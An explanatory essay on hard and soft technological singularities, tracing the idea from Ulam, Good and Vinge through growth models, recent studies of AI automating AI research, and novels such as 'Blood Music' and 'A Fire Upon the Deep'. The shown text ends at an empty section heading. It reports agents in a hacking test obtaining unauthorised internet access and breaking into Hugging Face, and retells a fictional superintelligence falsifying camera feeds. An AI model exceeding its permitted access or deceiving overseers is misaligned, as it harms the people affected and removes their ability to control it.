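# Hard and soft technological singularity, and how fiction about it has shaped public views

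## What a technological singularity is, and what makes it hard or soft

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people can no longer predict its course. The intelligence might be a computer, a network together with its users, or people with minds enhanced by drugs or electronics. Writers call the transition hard if it takes hours or days and gives little warning, and soft if it takes years or decades, long enough for people living through it to disagree about when it began and whether it has finished.

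Novelists and scientists have drawn on each other's ideas about the singularity for decades. Vernor Vinge, who named it, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000 and won five Hugo Awards for his science fiction. Stories about the arrival of greater minds are therefore part of the idea's history, and they may also influence what the public expects of artificial intelligence (AI). Readers might come away with very different expectations depending on whether a story has that arrival take a weekend or a century.

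### From an obituary to a NASA symposium

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary of John von Neumann, a leading mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

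Vinge later wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term", but the obituary leaves it unclear whether the phrase is von Neumann's or Ulam's summary. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's preceding remark, about the interests of humanity changing, but not around this one. In a December 1957 letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Nothing in the sentence indicates that either was talking about intelligent machines.

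The statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the idea of a singularity with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

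Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early, and he opened by claiming that the survival of man depended on it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess on what principles its successors would work. His argument contains no dates or durations, and its logic is the same whether each round of redesign takes an afternoon or ten years. The later dispute over hard and soft singularities is about how long this process would take.

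Vinge connected Ulam's word "singularity" with the machine Good had described. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled doing so on a scientific panel in 1982. He then used the word in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, and the dictionary's editors have found no earlier use in this sense. In the *Omni* piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As a science fiction writer, he also complained that this prospect made it impossible to write realistic stories about the far future.

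The longer statement came ten years later, at a symposium that a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, along with their users, wake up as a single intelligent entity.
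- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The last two are forms of what he called intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate mind. All but the biological route depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his date mainly on how steadily hardware was improving. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. As of October 2026, a little over four years of the window remain.

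Vinge argued from evolution that progress would speed up once superhuman minds existed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can test solutions only in the world itself. Humans can test solutions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these mental tests much faster still would differ from humans roughly as humans differ from other animals. Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, so technical abundance alone would not qualify. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's for this reason, since he read the remembered conversation as being about ordinary progress going very fast.

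### Three meanings of one word

Other people did not keep to Vinge's definition. In a Marc Stiegler story printed in *Analog* magazine in April 1989, a character credits Vinge with the idea but describes it as the time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone. This version leaves out the superhuman mind and is close to Ulam's report again.

As uses of the term "singularity" multiplied, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim, and most of the confusion comes from switching between the two.

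One school focuses on accelerating change, and its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will happen in the next few decades. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, according to the reference page on the LessWrong forum.

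Vinge's own school concerns prediction. The core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, because to know what a superhuman mind would do one would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky's example is chess: a person who could say where the computer Deep Blue would move next would have to play at Deep Blue's level. (The example has a limit. A spectator who cannot foresee a single move may still predict, quite safely, who will win.)

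It is hard to tell how much of the strong claim Vinge himself held. A biography by Elon University reports that he told the journalist Kevin Kelly that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on this. Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians email list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). During that debate, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" was hard to object to. The weaker claim is sensible, but it changes the thesis, because people can still say something about a future they understand less well.

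The remaining meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. The process then grows until it meets some physical limit. If the average were one half, a first improvement would lead to only one more in total, and the process would die out.

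Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the first superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 assumes both that a human can foresee what such minds will do and that those minds will not change the pace of doubling. Kurzweil's dated forecasts and Vinge's limit on prediction cannot both be right in their strong forms. Yudkowsky regarded Vinge's meaning of "singularity" as the original one, but the philosopher David Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* that people now often use the word for Good's intelligence explosion.

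None of these meanings determines how fast a singularity would happen. Smooth curves suggest a slow transition, and the horizon thesis doesn't specify a timescale. An intelligence explosion could be fast or slow, despite the name, depending on which feedback loop drives it. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes loops with very different delays. AI that improves software is delayed only by the time it takes to train the next model, while AI that improves chip production is delayed by the time it takes to build new factories.

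### Vinge's two takeoffs

Vinge (2005) gives the clearest definitions of hard and soft takeoffs, in the slides of a September 2005 talk. In a soft takeoff, the complete transition takes years, and even its exact beginning and end may be open to debate. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors".

He did not treat a hundred hours as the limit for a hard takeoff. In an interview with the consultancy Roland Berger, *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he said a hard takeoff could take "a few months (or a few hours!)" and a soft one years or decades. He described both months and hours as too fast for human planning. That seems to be his working criterion, and the hundred hours an example of it.

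For the soft, gradual kind, Vinge cited two non-fiction forecasts, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, and one novel, Charles Stross's *Accelerando*. For the hard, sudden kind, he cited only Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 magazine story that Bear expanded into a novel. He had already cited Bear in the 1993 essay for a picture of the major changes happening within hours. Although his only reading for a hard takeoff was fiction, he told the same audience that there were reasons to find one plausible, even likely. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he supported this view by pointing to the speed of malicious software and the rise of humans among the animals.

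He was hopeful only about the soft kind. He said changes this large were reason enough to be nervous, but he saw many grounds for hope if they came slowly, and mostly referred his listeners to Kurzweil and Moravec for these. He found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about the hard kind, which he said would begin more like a natural disaster than a social change, with the sort of warning that comes before an avalanche or an earthquake. He sketched ways it might happen, which he said would make fun stories, but few that anyone would want to be in. They included a side effect of an innocent experiment, an accidental marketing success and the climax of an arms race.

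The argument for a soft singularity therefore rests on keeping control, not on assuming that slow change is harmless. Vinge thought bans on research were futile because each advance in automation brings such a large advantage that a ban would only hand it to someone else. He proposed favouring intelligence amplification instead. He conceded that this might not slow events at all, but thought it could let researchers keep up as the runaway approached, and that the internet could bring very large numbers of thoughtful people into the deliberation. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their heads, so a machine that engineers designed from scratch might be much less destructive than an amplified person. Vinge accepted this as a real difficulty. In response, he suggested encouraging public research, so that not all the work would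 be secret and military, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

Seven years before the talk, he had said which outcome he expected. His contribution to the Hanson debate, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, divides the future for planning purposes into a case where the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable", a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Then, while calling it foolish to bet, he ranked specific scenarios by likelihood:

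1. A very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, that is, great numbers of small networked devices.
2. No singularity, because programmers never get beyond software engineering as they know it and complexity defeats them.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines growing into one larger organism.

He therefore thought a very hard takeoff, the future he found hardest to be hopeful about, was also the most probable. He gave no percentages, so his ranking doesn't show that he thought it more likely than not.

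The runner-up possibility, that no singularity happens, deserves more attention than it usually gets. In 2005 Vinge half-jokingly suggested how it could come about: the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system might grow in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so even exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

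Metaman raises the different problem that a singularity could be so gentle that nothing recognizable happens. Vinge expected Metaman to be a very gentle takeoff, and he recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had remarked that this version happened centuries ago. The definition of a soft takeoff allows people to dispute its dates, but in the extreme case they could also dispute whether it happened.

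### Four questions inside one distinction

Vinge's definitions combine a length of time with a lack of warning, and common usage has added two more ideas. These four ideas often appear together in stories, which is perhaps why people treat them as one, but they don't have to occur together.

How long a singularity takes depends on when one starts counting. Someone who counts from the first electronic computer will call almost any singularity gradual, while someone who counts from the first greater-than-human mind may call the same history sudden. Vinge's hundred hours cover only the transition itself, not the decades of research before it.

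The amount of warning people get does not always match how long a takeoff lasts. Vinge's arms race would end in a hard takeoff, but an arms race is fairly conspicuous, so people would have seen trouble of some kind coming. In the 1998 message, he wrote that intelligence amplification might develop slowly and still "sneak up on us", out of research that did not seem relevant to the public, before turning explosive.

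The glossary from AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, distinguishes how fast a takeoff is from whether it is continuous or contains a sudden jump. A takeoff can be continuous and eventually become very fast. Paul Christiano, for instance, predicts a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. This curve has no jump, but its last stretch would still feel abrupt to anyone living through it. Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, so a person can expect both a gradual start and the runaway self-improvement Good described. Nor does a hard takeoff require machines that improve themselves. Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement of AI by humans might produce a big enough leap before self-improvement began.

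A fourth question is how severe the outcome is, and popular usage mixes this into the distinction between hard and soft more than any of the others. In his 1993 essay, Vinge included the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results, and he did not make it depend on the speed of the transition. A transition that took forty years could still end in extinction, while one that took forty hours could, at least in principle, leave people better off.

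The TV Tropes page *The Singularity*, part of a collaborative catalogue of storytelling conventions, classifies singularities as soft or hard by their severity. Soft ones are technologies that cause an unforeseen change in society, as the steam engine, motorized transport and the computer did. Hard ones "end people; turn them into radio waves". By Vinge's standard, the steam engine is not a singularity, because it involved no greater mind, only the technical riches he had excluded from his definition in 1993. Both schemes count "Blood Music" as hard, because its change is sudden and transforms nearly everybody. They disagree about *Accelerando*. Vinge cited it as soft because the change takes years, but TV Tropes lists it as hard because of what its post-humans, descendants who have outgrown human limits, become.

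Even specialists had not settled on what the terms meant. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the "Strong Singularity" and preferred the "Soft". Hanson asked whether these people all meant the same thing by it. The distinction between hard and soft science fiction is separate. It concerns how closely a story keeps to established science, so a hard science-fiction writer can depict either kind of singularity.

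## Arguments for a sudden or a gradual transition

Good's feedback loop could run its course in days or take a century, depending on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. A one-line growth model makes the dependence exact:

dI/dt = c·I^k

In the equation dI/dt = cI^k, I is the capability of the best AI systems and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant c sets the general pace, and k is the return on capability. Doubling capability makes progress four times as fast if k is 2, but only about 1.4 times as fast if k is 0.5. Economists often describe the growth of technology this way, and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the same equation.

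### How the exponent sets the pace

Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though growth never stops. When k is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When k is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

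Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The rest of the timetable then depends entirely on k:

| k | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 22.6 years | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 24 months |

With k = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and their total approaches but never exceeds 24 months. After the eighth doubling, capability is 256 times its starting level and about 68 hours remain before the 24-month limit, which is less than the hundred hours Vinge gave for a hard takeoff.

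Christiano predicts growth of this kind, smooth but abrupt at the end. With k = 2, capability doubles by month 12, quadruples by month 18 and reaches 24 times its starting level by month 23. Someone who saw the first doubling and assumed exponential growth (k = 1) would expect the second at month 24, when the k = 2 formula reaches infinity. The two curves are still not far apart at month 18, when capability would be 4 times its starting level with k = 2 and 2.8 times with k = 1. People would have well over a year of accelerating progress as a warning, but they could easily mistake it for a gentler curve.

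### What the equation leaves out

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would become infinite. He treats the date at which the equation reaches infinity as a sign that something missing from it must take over before then. Animal populations, for instance, may grow exponentially for a while and then level off as they become crowded. An intelligence explosion could also level off as it neared some physical limit, though that limit might be very high.

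The equation also ignores the time each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the k = 2 example, the eighth doubling has to fit into 68 hours, yet a training run for a leading AI model can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Ord shows that if the generation time cannot shrink towards zero, capability never reaches infinity in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, but no one knows how far that would go.

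Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's example is dI/dt = I·log I, which makes capability grow as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent rises exponentially. The simple equation excludes this case because it gives exponential growth at k = 1 and growth that reaches infinity in finite time for any k above 1. Evidence that progress is accelerating is therefore not in itself evidence that it will end abruptly.

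The value of k is also unlikely to stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a burst of progress could stall. If training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses its chip at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

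Capability has no natural unit, so many recent models instead measure efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence. He suggests that this may serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence.

### Good's loop and Intel's

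I. J. Good thought the explosion would unquestionably follow, but in the growth model it follows only if k is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam uses Intel to illustrate the objection to a sudden transition. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next ones. The company already has far more than one human's intelligence and works on improving its own tools, yet the time between doublings of chip performance stayed roughly constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries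 from agriculture to semiconductors, where the return on existing technology is well below 1 and steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

Naam also calculates what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind rose with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.4). That successor could manage only a further 19%, and all the gains after the first AI would together only double its intelligence.

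Naam's arithmetic is right, but he bases the squared difficulty on an analogy with computational chemistry and gives no evidence that designing minds scales in the same way. His assumption also limits growth more than a low k does. With k = 0.5, capability keeps growing slowly forever because the AI can go on working, whereas Naam's AI stops after designing one successor. The novelist William Hertling, in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), replied to Naam by comparing the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, in which nobody knows the individual probabilities well enough to settle the answer.

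The Intel example is the stronger argument because its feedback loop has run for decades. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, including chips that improve chip design tools, but they think AI may take over more of the work. Intel's processors ran the design software while people did most of the thinking, so faster chips sped up only part of the process. If AI systems also did the thinking, each improvement would speed up nearly all of it. The Intel example is therefore better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

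Naam's other reason for doubt has become much less convincing. He argued that companies had little incentive to build strong AI, by which he largely meant sentient AI, and that very little work on it was under way. Leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research, whether or not the result is sentient.

### Spare hardware and missing experiments

A sudden transition could also start on computers that already exist. If only the software is missing, the world's installed chips could run many copies of it as soon as someone completes it. Writers on the subject call this a hardware overhang, and Yudkowsky has given it as one reason to expect a hard takeoff.

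Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run a workforce of this kind equal to 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. The estimate divides that total by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on research tasks of up to eight hours. It assumes AI systems that match top human researchers and cost no more to run than present ones.

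Twenty million artificial researchers would still need to run experiments, using whatever chips were not already running the researchers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. But researchers may not need experiments that large, since they can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

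Some better algorithms may also depend on better hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A company might therefore get the full benefit of a new method only after building more data centres.

J. Storrs Hall, who writes on nanotechnology and AI, raised a different objection in a 2008 paper, *Engineering Utopia*. He thought many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular. An AI would need to outperform the whole outside economy to improve its own hardware, software and supply of parts all at once, so these stories start with the superhuman ability they are meant to explain. Hall expected a young AI to do better by specializing in what it did well and buying the rest on the market, where other people's products kept improving. It would then grow with the economy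 rather than outpace it.

His objection works well against a lone AI that has to do everything, but less well against a large AI company, which already has chips, staff and customers. Cunningham and colleagues also show that the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. They consider an acceleration in these narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one in the broad abilities that raise economic output. In that case, AI could improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at less well-defined work.

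### Chimpanzees, culture and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a sudden transition comes from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same general architecture, though the human brain is roughly three times as large. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky inferred that modest changes in a mind's design can produce enormous changes in what it achieves, and that evolution produced them without a steep rise in difficulty. An AI might therefore go from well below human ability to well above it through a few improvements that looked minor to its programmers.

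In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how sudden the transition would be. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or hours, with most of the gains staying inside one system. Hanson replied that useful intelligence consists mainly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. Because firms across the economy discover, sell and copy these, he argued, no single project should be able to outgrow everyone else.

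The same disagreement affects how people interpret the chimpanzee example. If humans succeeded because they had better individual brains, then a better artificial brain might succeed just as dramatically. Hanson gave more weight to culture, the human ability to pass on what others have learned. On this account, the important change let knowledge accumulate across a population over thousands of years, and there may be no comparable change still to come. An AI trained on human writing already has access to much of that knowledge. The example is also a single case in which humans acquired both better brains and culture, so it cannot be used to separate their effects.

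Hanson also thought change could be fast. In his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, he compared the arrival of farming with that of industry and suggested that after another such transition, the world economy could double every week to month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether growth on that scale would happen in one place or across the whole economy.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the current growth rate of 3% a year, output takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Output that followed the k = 2 curve would count as slow, because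 after a 16-year doubling it would double in eight years, then four, then two, then one.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a somewhat worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first. Before anyone has an AI that can transform the economy in a year, several companies should have AI that can do it in four. He answers the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a small change in what it selected for could greatly improve those abilities. But AI companies work on useful abilities at every stage, which should leave fewer large gains to be found. This is a good reason to expect continuity, but it depends on companies knowing which abilities matter. If they missed an important one, its discovery could still produce a jump.

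### Slow institutions and a five-year takeoff

Greater intelligence might also arrive quickly but change the world slowly. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, argued this in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge. He said a superintelligence would still need people to build things, supply materials and agree to its plans. He therefore expected organizations and markets to hold back physical change for years, even if the machine could think extremely fast.

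Recent experience with data centres supports him. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies need these buildings to keep growing, and money and technical skill did not overcome the opposition. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much if scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation take as long as they do now.

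Software depends less on people's cooperation. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability coordinated with one another, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Slow institutions may also delay useful changes more than harmful ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it one patient at a time. More's argument also applies to the effects of AI rather than to its abilities. Those abilities could grow very quickly inside a company, with few visible effects, until the company or its AI used them outside.

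The AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes a position between Yudkowsky's and More's. He doubts that an AI could go from human level to far beyond it in five minutes but finds five years plausible, and he calls this a "semihard" takeoff. Like Hall, he expects a new human-level AI to earn money and spread through the economy as companies and governments put copies to work. Five years allows time for this and for some public debate. A five-year takeoff is soft by Vinge's definition, but a government could take that long to pass and implement a single major law.

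### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI systems now do a large share of the work at the companies that make them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimated that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. That spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

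Heavy use of AI does not necessarily mean faster progress. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 and describes observers as divided. Some expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. Figures on code and spending fit both views, since earlier tools also helped programmers a great deal without setting off an intelligence explosion.

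Anthropic staff who answered a survey thought AI made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues consider that very likely too high. Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress that it could attribute to AI. The staff could still be right about their own tasks, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments, so a laboratory whose staff work four times as fast does not progress four times as fast.

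The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a more direct test. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast, and AI agents have contributed little so far. The evaluation organization METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, much of it on ideas that failed, though it stressed how uncertain this number is. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and further progress depends on whether anyone can build one with a longer reach.

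AI systems appear to be getting better at choosing what to try next in AI research, a kind of judgement that people have often expected to remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report that when decisions made during AI research were compared, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers about half the time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases.

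Cunningham and colleagues use evidence of this sort to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that a one-point gain from better algorithms requires them to be about 15% more efficient. If a percentage increase in research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage, each point gained must make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

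They then estimate the actual gain. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the reported fourfold productivity gain were accurate and entirely due to those 16 points, it would be only about 9% per point. The authors conclude that the feedback loops seem to be getting stronger but are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without more people or computing power. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

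In a paper published on 28 September 2026 by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a version of the growth equation in which k equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra research labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Estimates from three fields of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes k about 1.39.

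With this value, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. In the example with a 12-month first doubling, ten doublings would take just under four years. Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. The formula reaches infinity about two months later, so its predictions near that point deserve little trust.

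The value of k is very uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90% range includes both values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would speed up. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make k too high. But the estimates leave out most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make k too low. The calculation also assumes that AI can do all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

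This k of 1.39 does not contradict the finding that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength for a period when people still do much of the work, and Chan and colleagues cite that result and agree that present gains fall below the threshold. The size of the shortfall depends on the return to research, which neither group knows well. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1, while the estimates that Chan and colleagues use for a similar quantity range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, the required gain per point would fall from 15% to about 8%, slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. However, the two measures of return are not quite the same, since one includes computing power in research effort and the other counts only labour, and the 9% relies on the fourfold productivity gain that is probably exaggerated.

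## Novels of the sudden singularity

Chan and colleagues estimated that about a year and a half after AI took over AI research, progress could be more than ten times as fast as it is now. Novelists have imagined much shorter transitions, in which the decisive stage lasts an afternoon or even a few seconds. But their stories tend to begin with a long, slow stage that few people recognize as dangerous.

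### An experiment in the bloodstream

Vinge's own example of a hard takeoff, Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (story 1983, novel 1985), involves engineered cells instead of electronic computers. According to EBSCO's reference article *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, the main character, Vergil Ulam, is a 32-year-old bioengineer at Genetron, a California laboratory, where he experiments without permission on lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. He gets their DNA to work as a computer. The magazine Kirkus Reviews describes the resulting cells as being as intelligent as mice.

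His employer finds out and orders him to stop, so Ulam injects himself with the cells to save them. (EBSCO places the injection after his dismissal, while Kirkus Reviews presents it as a response to the order.) *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, on the culture website HILOBROW, recounts that the cells become self-aware inside his body. They rebuild him and then start on other people. The laboratory research takes much longer than the transformation of the outside world, and Vinge had that transformation in mind when he cited Bear for major changes within hours.

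Hardly anyone notices the danger in time. Ulam's friend Edward Milligan recognizes it and kills him, but the cells have already spread. Genetron probably had the last good chance to stop them, while they were still in its laboratory, but its order to destroy them drove Ulam to smuggle them out. They go on to absorb most living things in North America, though a few people are immune. The cells also preserve much of the absorbed people's knowledge and memories, so it is debatable whether those people have died.

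### An archive and its instructions

Vinge (1992) opened his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* with a hard takeoff. Researchers from a human civilization, Straumli Realm, find an archive that has lain underground for perhaps five billion years. They expect to spend one to five years learning secrets from it that will make their home rich. They intend to be careful, so they bring their own computers, and they think of the archive as a library that can do nothing by itself. But it contains instructions for building things, and the researchers follow them. They add one machine after another to a local network until it can run a mind far beyond their own, which Vinge calls a Power.

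This slow stage takes about a year. When the Power is barely three days old, two programs on the network, copied from two of the researchers, discuss it. Some days later, it is less than an hour from completing itself. It then discovers that the humans have loaded an unexplained data container onto a ship that is trying to escape, and it rushes the final stage. In five to ten seconds, it changes more than a human civilization would in ten thousand years, a pace 30 to 60 billion times faster. Counted from the Power's birth, the episode probably lasts a little longer than the hundred hours Vinge later gave for a hard takeoff.

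Some of the researchers suspect something, and for days they have been putting their children into cold sleep aboard a freighter, calling it routine preparation for departure. The Power lets them continue because it still has uses for them, and it falsifies every camera feed and every message from home. The trap included a safety precaution, suggested by the archive months earlier, that left the settlement without supply ships. The researchers could have prevented the disaster only by refusing to build what the archive described.

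They do limit it. One ship explodes, and the Power wrongly believes that the container has gone with it. The freighter escapes with something from the same archive that may be an antidote. In an introduction to the novel, the critic John Clute (2020) describes the suspense that follows as six hundred pages long. Elsewhere in the galaxy, the Power empties whole civilizations. According to a prediction later in Vinge's novel, physical death will spread through the conquered region over ten years before settlers cautiously return. The antidote eventually works, and EBSCO describes the galaxy as saved, with a substantial part of its high civilization set back for some time.

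Vinge also restricted where such a mind could exist. Clute explains that Vinge's galaxy has four zones. Thought is almost impossible near the centre, and machines are very unlikely to become conscious in the zone where humans evolved. Godlike minds can arise only beyond the outermost boundary. These invented laws let Vinge keep writing about human adventures in a galaxy that contains Powers, and so get round the problem he had complained about in *Omni*.

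### One afternoon at a chip company

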